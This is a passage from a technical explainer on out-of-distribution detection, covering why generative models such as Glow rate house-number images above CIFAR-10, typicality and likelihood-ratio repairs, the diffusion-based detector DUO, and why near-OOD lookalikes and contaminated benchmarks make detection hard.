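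Researchers usually report these likelihoods in bits per dimension. For an image with $d$ pixel values,

$$\text{BPD}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}.$$

This is roughly the number of bits per value that an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the image. A pixel value can take 256 levels, so a model that treated all levels as equally likely would need 8 bits per value. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood and therefore a lower novelty score. The table gives the averages for Glow. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, FashionMNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

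| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 images, and even than to its own training images, which average 3.386 bits per value. The gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits for each of an image's 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image, so the density of a typical house number is about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical test image. The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods lies higher, so a few odd images don't explain the average. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would pass the house numbers and mostly flag animals and vehicles.

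Nalisnick and colleagues found the same problem with PixelCNN and the VAE. A Glow trained on CelebA, which contains celebrity portraits, also rated the house numbers in SVHN above faces. One trained on ImageNet rated the two CIFAR collections slightly higher than ImageNet, and SVHN much higher. The effect isn't symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not rate CIFAR-10 higher. Images of a single flat colour got the highest likelihood of all the inputs they tried, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

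SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so overtraining was not the cause. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models gave almost the same result, so the cause was not an unlucky training run either. The Glow model used was smaller than the original but scored nearly as well on CIFAR-10 (3.46 against 3.35), so it wasn't simply a poor model.

Other groups found the problem at about the same time. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Choi and Jang (2018) independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result for Glow. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found that PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, detected outliers unreliably. They reduced the problem with outlier exposure, which again requires examples of unfamiliar data.

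### High density, almost no probability

A Gaussian model is simple enough to show exactly how a model can give high density to inputs that it would almost never produce. Suppose the familiar data consist of $d = 3072$ independent values, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is this same distribution, so it contains no error at all. Its log-density is

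$$\log p(x) = -\frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

which depends only on the squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$. Each squared value averages 1, so the model's own samples have a squared length of about 3,072.

Now suppose that unfamiliar data arrive with the same mean but half the standard deviation. Their squared values average 0.25, so their squared length is about 768. On average, their log-density is higher than that of the model's own samples by

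$$\frac{1}{2}(3072 - 768) = 1152 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The unfamiliar data therefore have about $10^{500}$ times the density of the familiar data, so a detector that flags low-density data would pass all of them.

The unfamiliar data are nevertheless easy to recognise. The log-density of the model's own samples has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2}$, or about 39 nats, so the log-density of the unfamiliar data is about 29 standard deviations above the usual value. The model would practically never produce such an input, because probability is density multiplied by volume. The familiar samples lie in a thin shell around the centre with a radius of about 55. A shell with half the radius and half the thickness has about $10^{925}$ times less volume. Its density is $10^{500}$ times higher, so its probability is about $10^{425}$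 times lower.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that deep generative models behave in the same way. The typical set of a distribution contains the inputs whose $-\log p(x)$ is close to its average value $H$, the entropy. For a single input,

$$\lvert -\log p(x) - H \rvert \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how close is close enough. In the Gaussian example this is the shell. The centre has the highest density of all but lies outside the typical set. Similarly, an all-black image has the highest density of any input they tried on the FashionMNIST model, yet the model never generates one. The CIFAR-10 model never generates anything that looks like a house number either.

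### Competing explanations

The Gaussian example shows that density can mislead even when the model is perfect, but not that this is what happens with house numbers. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, some of which describe the same effect at different levels.

**Lower variance.** Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause inside Glow. A flow $f$ computes the log-density of an image as a sum of two terms,

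$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|,$$

where $p_z$ is the Gaussian density of the transformed image and the other term corrects for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. House numbers got slightly lower values than CIFAR-10 images on the Gaussian term, as they should, and much higher values on the volume term. But the volume term wasn't the root of the problem. When the researchers built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every image, house numbers still came out as more likely.

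This simpler version allowed them to calculate why. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic curve around the average image, $x_0$, and assumed that both collections have the same average. The difference in expected log-likelihood between unfamiliar data $q$ and training data $p^*$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}.$$

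$\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ are the covariance matrices, which record how widely each dataset spreads around the average. The second derivative describes how the log-density curves. In this version of Glow it curves downward in every direction, like a hill, so data that spread less stay nearer the top, where likelihood is higher. SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's words. Its pixel variances, summed over all positions, are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the three colour channels, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever parameter values the model learns.

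Two other predictions of this explanation hold. ImageNet has the highest variance of these collections, so a model trained on it should rate the others as more likely, and it did. Lowering the variance of images by moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise their likelihood, and it did for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For the same reason, an X-ray with poor contrast might look more familiar to a model than a good one. The calculation is only a local approximation, as the researchers acknowledge, and it doesn't cover the ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies between images.

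**Simpler images.** Serrà and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, attribute the problem to image complexity. The average number of bits that a model $p$ needs for images from another distribution $q$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x)] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of data from $q$ under a perfect model of $q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}$, is the increase from using the wrong model. It is never negative, and it is the only one of the two terms that reflects unfamiliarity.

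The Glow results in the table give only rough estimates of both parts, because the trained models approximate perfect ones. House numbers take 2.057 bits per dimension under the model trained on them and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, so the penalty for their unfamiliarity is about 0.33 bits. But CIFAR-10 images take 3.464 bits even under their own model, and house numbers are so much simpler that the penalty doesn't make up the difference. For handwritten digits under the clothing model, the penalty is 0.57 bits on a base of 1.262, and the total is still well below the 2.958 bits for clothing.

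Complexity and variance usually go together, since a flat image has little of either, but one can change without the other. Scrambling the pixels in a photo of a house number would make it much harder to compress without changing the spread of its pixel values. A model that predicts pixels from their neighbours would presumably rate the scrambled image as far less likely, which complexity would explain but variance wouldn't.

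**Local pixel correlations.** *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the problem to flows learning mostly about photos in general, rather than about the subjects of their training photos. A layer in the flow model Glow leaves half of its inputs unchanged and uses them to shift and scale the other half. The layer does this much better once it has learned that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. This is true of almost any photo, so a layer trained on photos of horses works as well on photos of house numbers.

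Li and colleagues found signs of the same thing in a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They took a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, added noise to close-up photos of textures, and had the model remove it. The model often restored the textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. As a detector, it failed badly on textures and did reasonably well on photos of plants and animals. So the explanation applies beyond flows, except for the details specific to flow layers.

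Flows and VAEs usually map images onto a single Gaussian, called the prior. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) argue that this single peak is a bad match for data that form separate groups, and that a mixture of several peaks lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images. This is consistent with the variance calculation by Nalisnick and colleagues, which shows that replacing the Gaussian with another density wouldn't help if that density's logarithm curves downward everywhere. The result doesn't cover a mixture with well-separated peaks, because its density dips between them. But the developer has to choose the peaks, and nothing ensures that unfamiliar images fall between them.

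*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) argues that errors in the model's estimated density are a more plausible cause than the typical set. If CIFAR-10 contains no house numbers, its true density should be close to zero on them, and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. The typical-set explanation would hold for the true distribution only if house numbers were possible CIFAR-10 images that hardly ever turn up, which is hard to believe.

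This argument is convincing about the true distribution, but it doesn't contradict the evidence about trained models. A model may learn the wrong density and also, like the Gaussian, concentrate its samples away from its densest regions. The variance calculation suggests where some of the error comes from. If no setting of the simplified Glow's parameters can rank SVHN below CIFAR-10, more training can't correct the ranking, and the fault lies in the model's design. Better models might therefore help in principle, but only if they correct that fault.

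### Repairs based on likelihood

The typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. For a batch of $M$ inputs it computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left\lvert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(\tilde x_m) - H \right\rvert$$

and flags the batch if $\hat\epsilon$ is above a threshold. The training images supply the estimate of $H$. To set the threshold, the researchers repeatedly drew batches of the same size from familiar images that they had held back from training, and chose the value that about 99% of those batches stayed below.

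With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house numbers and all batches of ten, while flagging only 1% of familiar batches. That reverses the original failure, but the test fails elsewhere:

- With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, it flagged only about 20% of batches even when each batch held 150 images. The authors attribute this to CIFAR-10 being a subset of CIFAR-100. The two collections actually have different classes, but they are similar kinds of photo and get similar likelihoods, which is enough to defeat the test.
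- With Glow trained on celebrity faces, both CIFAR collections had likelihoods so close to those of the faces that the unfamiliar images looked slightly more typical than new faces did.
- With PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged 1% of batches of NotMNIST, a collection of pictures of letters, at every batch size in the main results. With a VAE it flagged 99% of pairs. The same data can therefore be easy or impossible to detect depending on the model.

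The typicality test needs a batch of inputs, which is a serious problem for user warnings. A hospital could use the test to notice that a new scanner has changed its images, but a doctor needs a warning about one patient. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) tested the typicality score on single images. Its AUROC was 0.714 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.558 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

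Choi and colleagues proposed an ensemble score called the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC). It takes an image's average log-likelihood across several models and lowers it when the models disagree. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its reported performance and saw no rigorous reason why it should measure how well an input fits. In tests by Javid and colleagues, WAIC scored 0.760 on SVHN but 0.476 on CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing.

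Another approach is to subtract whatever the familiar and unfamiliar images have in common. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a background model on perturbed copies of the training data. The perturbation should destroy the content that makes the data distinctive but keep general properties such as smoothness. Their score is a likelihood ratio,

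$$\log p(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x),$$

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose, with invented background figures, that a CIFAR-10 image costs 3.46 bits per dimension under the main model and 3.80 under the background model, while a house number costs 2.39 and 2.42. The main model saves 0.34 bits on the CIFAR-10 image and 0.03 on the house number, so the detector can now flag the house number even though its likelihood is higher.

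The likelihood-ratio method works only if the background model captures the misleading part of the likelihood and nothing else. The developer has to decide how to perturb the background model's training images, which means guessing how unfamiliar images will differ from familiar ones. Near-OOD inputs are also difficult. A photo of a wolf has much of the structure of a photo of a dog, so a model trained on dogs may give the wolf almost as high a likelihood ratio as it gives a dog.

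Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity without training another model. They compress the image with a standard program and subtract the compressed length $L(x)$, in bits:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A high score means that the model assigns the image a lower likelihood than its complexity would predict. The compression program acts as the background model, so the score is another likelihood ratio. It also has the same weakness, because a general-purpose program contains no information about the difference between a dog and a wolf. When Javid and colleagues applied the correction to diffusion likelihoods, the average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets fell from 0.584 to 0.576. This doesn't show that the correction fails for flows or PixelCNN, but if complexity were a general explanation, the correction should have produced some improvement.

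### Diffusion models and DUO

Diffusion models offer a score that avoids likelihoods. The detector adds noise to an image, lets the model remove it, and measures how far the result is from the original. With $x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t \varepsilon$ for the noisy version, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ set the mix at noise level $t$, and $D$ is the denoiser, the reconstruction error is

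$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert D(x_t, t) - x\rVert^2.$$

Reconstruction error can be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, even though a denoiser trained on faces, for example, should restore faces better than other things. Javid and colleagues measured reconstruction error with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.148, which means that in about 85% of pairs the house number looked more familiar than the CIFAR-10 image.

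Their explanation has the same form as the split between entropy and penalty. They prove that, for an ideal denoiser, the average error on unfamiliar images minus the average error on familiar ones is

$$\Delta(t) = B(t) + \frac{\beta_t^4}{\alpha_t^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q_t}\lVert\nabla\log p_t - \nabla\log q_t\rVert^2,$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the densities of the noisy familiar and unfamiliar images. The last term is the penalty for using a denoiser made for other images, and it is never negative. $B(t)$ compares how hard each kind of image is to denoise with a denoiser made for it. Simple images are easy to denoise, so $B(t)$ can be negative enough to outweigh the penalty.

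The reconstruction error can also be misleading when both kinds of data are equally complex. Javid and colleagues analyse familiar data that lie on two parallel sheets, with unfamiliar data on the plane halfway between. In one dimension, the familiar values are −1 and 1, equally often, and the unfamiliar value is 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best denoiser for the familiar data returns $\tanh(x_t)$. When the noise makes it unclear whether the value was −1 or 1, this denoiser returns something near 0, which is close to the unfamiliar value but far from both familiar ones. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is about 0.45 for familiar values and 0.39 for the unfamiliar value, so the unfamiliar value looks more familiar.

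The denoiser's sensitivity still gives the unfamiliar value away. Halfway between −1 and 1, a small change in the noisy input tips the balance towards one or the other, so the output changes quickly. The average slope of $\tanh$ is about 0.61 for the unfamiliar value and 0.45 for the familiar ones. The detector DUO, short for "dual readout", combines the two signals. It measures the reconstruction error, then nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly one of the network's intermediate layers responds. After putting both on a common scale, it takes a weighted average:

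$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_{\text{reconstruction}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_{\text{sensitivity}}(x).$$

DUO needs no examples of unfamiliar data. It chooses the layer and the weight $\gamma$ using 500 familiar images, with rotated or flipped copies of them as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. The table gives AUROCs, with the familiar dataset named first in each pair. EigenScore is an earlier detector that measures a diffusion model's uncertainty about the clean image.

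| Score | Average of 12 pairs | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 |
| Typicality | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.558 | 0.538 |
| Reconstruction error alone | 0.704 | 0.148 | 0.601 | 0.524 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 |

The house-number problem is close to solved on this benchmark, but the near-OOD results vary much more. When CIFAR-100 is familiar and CIFAR-10 is not, DUO scores the familiar image as more novel in about a third of image pairs. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photos cut down from ImageNet, it scored 0.952 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 0.855 with CIFAR-100. Its average over four near-OOD dataset pairs was 0.835. Another diffusion-based detector, DiffPath, did better on TinyImageNet, with 0.993 and 0.995, but was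 close to chance on the two CIFAR pairs, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar data will arrive can't tell which detector to choose.

DUO can also fail on images that no person would confuse. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC on celebrity faces was 0.544. Using some of the faces to choose its layer and noise levels raised that to 0.769, and the average over all 12 pairs rose from 0.897 to 0.920. As with classifier features, some of the useful information is present, but finding it requires examples of the unfamiliar data.

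These tests are small, with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images for each pair, most of them only 32 pixels wide. DUO is fairly quick, at 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, but it requires a diffusion model trained on the familiar data, so a hospital would first have to train one on its X-rays. The hospital might do better to start from a large general network such as DINOv3, since the simple distance that Barkley and colleagues computed from DINOv3 features separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better than DUO did.

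### Objections in principle

All the repairs are based on the assumption that a suitably corrected density can measure novelty. There are two reasons to doubt this, even for a perfect model.

Densities depend on how one writes the data down. Suppose a measurement $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $p(x) = 2x$. The value 0.2 then has density 0.4 and the value 0.9 has density 1.8, so 0.2 looks more novel. If someone records the cube $y = x^3$ instead, nothing about the measured objects changes, but the density becomes

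$$p(y) = \frac{p(x)}{\lvert dy/dx\rvert} = \frac{2x}{3x^2} = \frac{2}{3x}.$$

The density is now 3.33 for the first object and 0.74 for the second, so the second looks more novel. With $y = x^2$ the density is 1 everywhere and nothing looks novel. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) builds on this effect, which matters in practice because image files commonly store brightness on a curved scale and not in proportion to the light. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by always using the same file format, but the format then partly determines which images count as unfamiliar, and nobody designed it for that purpose.

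The objection also applies to the typical set, because its definition uses the density. Li and colleagues add that what counts as typical depends on which property one measures. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, an input whose values are all exactly 1 has length $\sqrt{3072}$, which puts it in the middle of the shell, so it looks typical. But the average of its values is 1, about 55 standard deviations from the expected average of 0, while the averages of the model's samples stay within a few hundredths of 0. The centre of the distribution has a typical average but a highly unusual length.

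The other objection is that $p(x)$ answers a different question. A detector should estimate how probable it is that an input is unfamiliar, and by Bayes' rule the odds are

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{familiar})}.$$

A generative model of the familiar data supplies only $p(x\mid\text{familiar})$. The ratio $p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})/p(x\mid\text{familiar})$ also requires the density of the unfamiliar data. This ratio doesn't depend on how the input is recorded, because a change of scale affects both densities equally. In the Glow results, an average house-number image takes about 0.33 fewer bits per dimension to encode under the SVHN model than under the CIFAR-10 model, or about 1,020 fewer bits for the whole image. A developer who knew that house numbers were coming could therefore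 train both models and recognise them with near certainty. A developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar data to expect has no density for the numerator. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove more generally that no method can guarantee to do better than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar data matter.

If density and novelty are different things, a better density model is not necessarily a better detector. Li and colleagues tested this in several ways. In their simplest example, familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly also has mean 0, and scoring data by its density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, the model fits the familiar data badly but rates larger values as less likely, and the AUROC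 rises to about 0.92, the best possible for these two distributions. Moving the mean far to the right would make detection fail. The example shows that a good fit and good detection are separate goals, and that improving detection requires knowing where the unfamiliar data lie.

Their experiments on images support the same conclusion. They fitted the model behind the Mahalanobis score, a Gaussian for each ImageNet class, to the features of a ResNet-50, then gradually worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariance with a trivial one. With each step, the likelihood of familiar images fell and detection of ImageNet-OOD improved. They also trained flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The flows with the worst fit were poor detectors. Detection improved with the fit up to a point, then got worse.

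One reason is that a good density model learns distinctions that a detector should ignore. Li and colleagues describe a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, and an accurate model will rate any dog as far more novel than any cat. A detector meant to catch other animals should model only "dog" and "cat", but one meant to catch a new breed of dog would need to model breeds, so the right level of detail depends on what the warning is for.

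## Why are inputs close to the training data the hardest to catch?

Detectors tend to do best on inputs that a person would also recognize as unfamiliar. A doctor who gives a knee X-ray to a chest X-ray program can see the mistake on the screen, so a warning tells her little. She can't see which diseases are missing from the program's list, or that its training images of a disease all came from older patients. A warning is therefore most useful for near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, but detectors miss these inputs most often.

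Warnings about far-OOD inputs are still useful when nobody looks at the inputs, but detectors don't always catch even these. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, which a covered or broken camera might produce. With one network trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score missed every image, while MSP caught them all. These failures are easy to fix because a few lines of code can reject a blank image, but nobody can write a similar rule for a disease that looks almost like another.

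### Overlapping scores

Familiar inputs don't all get the same novelty score. Some photos of dogs are dark, cropped or taken from odd angles, and the threshold must be high enough to let nearly all of them pass without a warning. An airplane may score far above that threshold, but a wolf differs from a dog in only a few respects, so its score may be no higher than that of an unusual dog photo.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar inputs have the same spread but a mean of $d$. The threshold that passes 95% of familiar inputs is then 1.645. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

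$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d),$$

where FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass unflagged.

| Separation $d$ | AUROC | Unflagged, of 100 unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 74 |

The detector would miss more than a third of the unfamiliar inputs despite its AUROC of 0.92. The score is high because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones a warning system can't use because they would flag a large share of familiar inputs and annoy users.

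Park and colleagues measured how the separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs shrinks as the unfamiliar ones get closer to the training data. They computed the curvature of a network's loss with respect to its weights, which tends to be greater on unfamiliar inputs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the largest curvature was 6.1 times as large on near-OOD datasets as on familiar inputs, and 16.9 times as large on far-OOD ones. For an ImageNet classifier, the ratios were only 1.7 and 2.8. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover so many kinds of object that almost any photo has something in common with one of them.

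### Current scores

The usual small test uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The two share a format and style, and some of their classes are very close. For example, CIFAR-10's truck class excludes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. The larger tests use ImageNet as the familiar data and SSB-hard or NINCO as the unfamiliar data. SSB-hard contains images from classes that are close to ImageNet's in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", which has 5,879 images in 64 classes.

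*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterNeg, one of the strongest recent detectors, which is built on the vision-language model CLIP. Like NegLabel, InterNeg uses negative labels, but it chooses them by comparing candidate words with images, because a word whose meaning is far from the known names can still match a familiar image by accident. On one ImageNet picture of a triceratops, the negative label "Amauropelta", a genus of fern, scored higher than "triceratops". InterNeg averages the features of 16 training images for each class and accepts a word only if it is further from every class average than that class's own name is. During use, it also turns images that it confidently classifies as unfamiliar into extra negative labels.

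| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Group | AUROC | Unflagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 0.918 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | near | 0.985 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 (scenes) | far | 0.976 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | far | 1.000 | 0 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard | near | 0.802 | 70 |
| ImageNet | NINCO | near | 0.842 | 61 |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O (varied photos) | far | 0.937 | 32 |
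| ImageNet | Textures | far | 0.967 | 18 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (plants) | far | 0.997 | 0 |

The system would leave 61 of 100 NINCO images unflagged, and 95 of 100 ordinary ImageNet images. The simple model fits these results quite well. It predicts 59 unflagged images from the AUROC on NINCO and 67 from the AUROC on SSB-hard.

Far-OOD detection has improved much faster than near-OOD detection. Xu and colleagues report results for MCM, a CLIP-based detector from 2022, on the same ImageNet tests. The average FPR95 on the far-OOD datasets fell from 69% with MCM to 17% with InterNeg, while on the near-OOD datasets it fell from 79% to 65%.

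InterNeg's design may explain part of this. It keeps only the 2,000 accepted words that are furthest overall from the known classes, so it tends to drop the names of lookalikes, as NegLabel does. It adds extra labels only from images that already look clearly unfamiliar, and few near-OOD images do. It also can't learn from unfamiliar images until it has processed some, so it helps least with the first unusual patient. Xu and colleagues tested streams with as few as one unfamiliar image per 1,000 familiar ones, and InterNeg still did better than its closest rival, but those unfamiliar images were far-OOD scenes.

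Training on artificial near-OOD images hasn't closed the gap either. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with a familiar photo, such as one of a panda, and had a language model list the other things in it, such as bamboo and a railing. An image generator then gradually replaced the panda with these things while keeping the style and setting. They used the generated images to adjust CLIP's image features and the negative labels. The method was aimed at near-OOD inputs, but it lowered FPR95 only from NegLabel's 74.7% to 71.7% on near-OOD datasets, compared with a drop from 25.7% to 17.1% on far-OOD ones. Detecting that the panda is missing from a picture of bamboo is a different problem from telling a panda from another black-and-white bear.

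Other methods beat InterNeg on some near-OOD tests. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, LAPT, which requires training, had an average near-OOD FPR95 of 58.9% on ImageNet, against InterNeg's 65.4%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a simple distance that Barkley and colleagues computed from the largest DINOv3 features had an AUROC of 0.970, against InterNeg's 0.918. The small CIFAR test may be close to solved, but on ImageNet even LAPT fails to flag more than half of the near-OOD images.

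### Lookalikes

Averages over a whole dataset hide which inputs a detector misses. Bitterwolf and colleagues broke down the results for their best detector, the Mahalanobis score with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21K.

| Unfamiliar class | Familiar class it resembles | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | bagel | 84% |
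| Chicken quesadilla | burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | carbonara | 69% |

Most people couldn't tell a fur seal from a sea lion, so a user would accept the wrong label, and the detector would not flag it. The photos do contain enough information to separate the two animals. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, labeled 92% of these images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions. But as with the dogs and cats shown to the small classifier, nothing in the familiar classes requires a network to learn the difference. Most people would spot the donut, though, so an input that is close to the training data for a detector may not be close for a person.

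Which classes go undetected also depends on the network. A second network, ConvNeXt, missed long-tailed silverfish that the transformer caught. A better average can come almost entirely from the easier classes. With the transformer, the maximum logit had a lower average FPR95 than MSP but almost no advantage on the hardest classes. A developer who expects a particular lookalike, such as one disease that mimics another, should test detection on that lookalike rather than rely on the average.

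### Errors in the tests

Near-OOD tests are hard to build well because their images must resemble the familiar classes without belonging to them. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew 400 random images from each of the common test datasets for ImageNet and looked for objects from its 1,000 classes. In three of the datasets, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar images contained one.

| Test dataset | Images with a familiar object |
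|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some classes overlapped with ImageNet classes under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places, since ImageNet has a class for hay. Other images happened to include an object from an ImageNet class, such as the zebras often shown in the "striped" pictures in Textures or the plates often included in photos of table knives.

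Test images that are labelled out-of-distribution but contain a familiar object make detectors look worse than they are, and they penalise good detectors most. In one photo of an empty desert road, a strong network recognised a pole, an ImageNet class, and passed the image with high confidence. A weaker network recognised nothing and flagged the image, so the test marked it correct and the strong network wrong. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images that a strong detector appeared to miss contained a familiar object.

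The 70% miss rate on SSB-hard is therefore probably too high. If 41.6% of its images contain familiar objects and 95% of those pass, as ordinary familiar images do, the miss rate on the rest is

$$\frac{69.96 - 0.95 \times 41.6}{100 - 41.6} \approx 52\%.$$

If the contaminated images pass no more often than the others, the rate stays at 70%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between. NINCO doesn't have this problem, because its makers inspected every image, and InterNeg still missed 61% of them. ImageNet-OOD is a larger hand-cleaned alternative, with 31,807 images in 637 classes according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Even with clean data, the 61% doesn't estimate what a deployed system would miss, because Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the NINCO classes partly for their difficulty, and they point out that nobody can draw a random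 sample of every input a system might receive.

Their definition of "unfamiliar" also differs from what a user might want. An image counts as unfamiliar only if it contains no familiar object at all. One of their examples shows a flying fox (a kind of bat) with oranges in the background. A network that passes the image because it recognises the oranges has made no mistake under this definition, but someone who wanted to identify the animal would get "orange" and no warning. Similarly, a chest X-ray can show a disease on the program's list and another that isn't.

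Balachandran traced the worse-than-guessing score on scanned memos to a different kind of error, a leak of memos into the training data. Retraining the network without them raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Using advertisements, which the network had never seen, as the unfamiliar class also worked, giving an AUROC of 0.936 without retraining.

He also proposes a way to spot such leaks without retraining. A network that trained on memos has learned to separate them from other documents, so a linear classifier given labeled examples can separate them perfectly, while detectors without such examples do badly. In settings he built to test this, checking for that combination identified 18 of 20 leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among the 24 standard pairs he checked, it raised one alarm, with CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as unfamiliar. He attributes this alarm to the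 difficulty of the pair, and he is probably right, but it shows that a very hard test can produce the same result as a leaky one.

### A limit on what detectors can learn

Better tests wouldn't remove all the difficulty. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues asked whether a detector trained only on familiar data can be guaranteed to work. They call detection learnable if, as familiar data accumulate, some training method's error approaches that of the best detector in the family the developer is using, such as networks of a certain design. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

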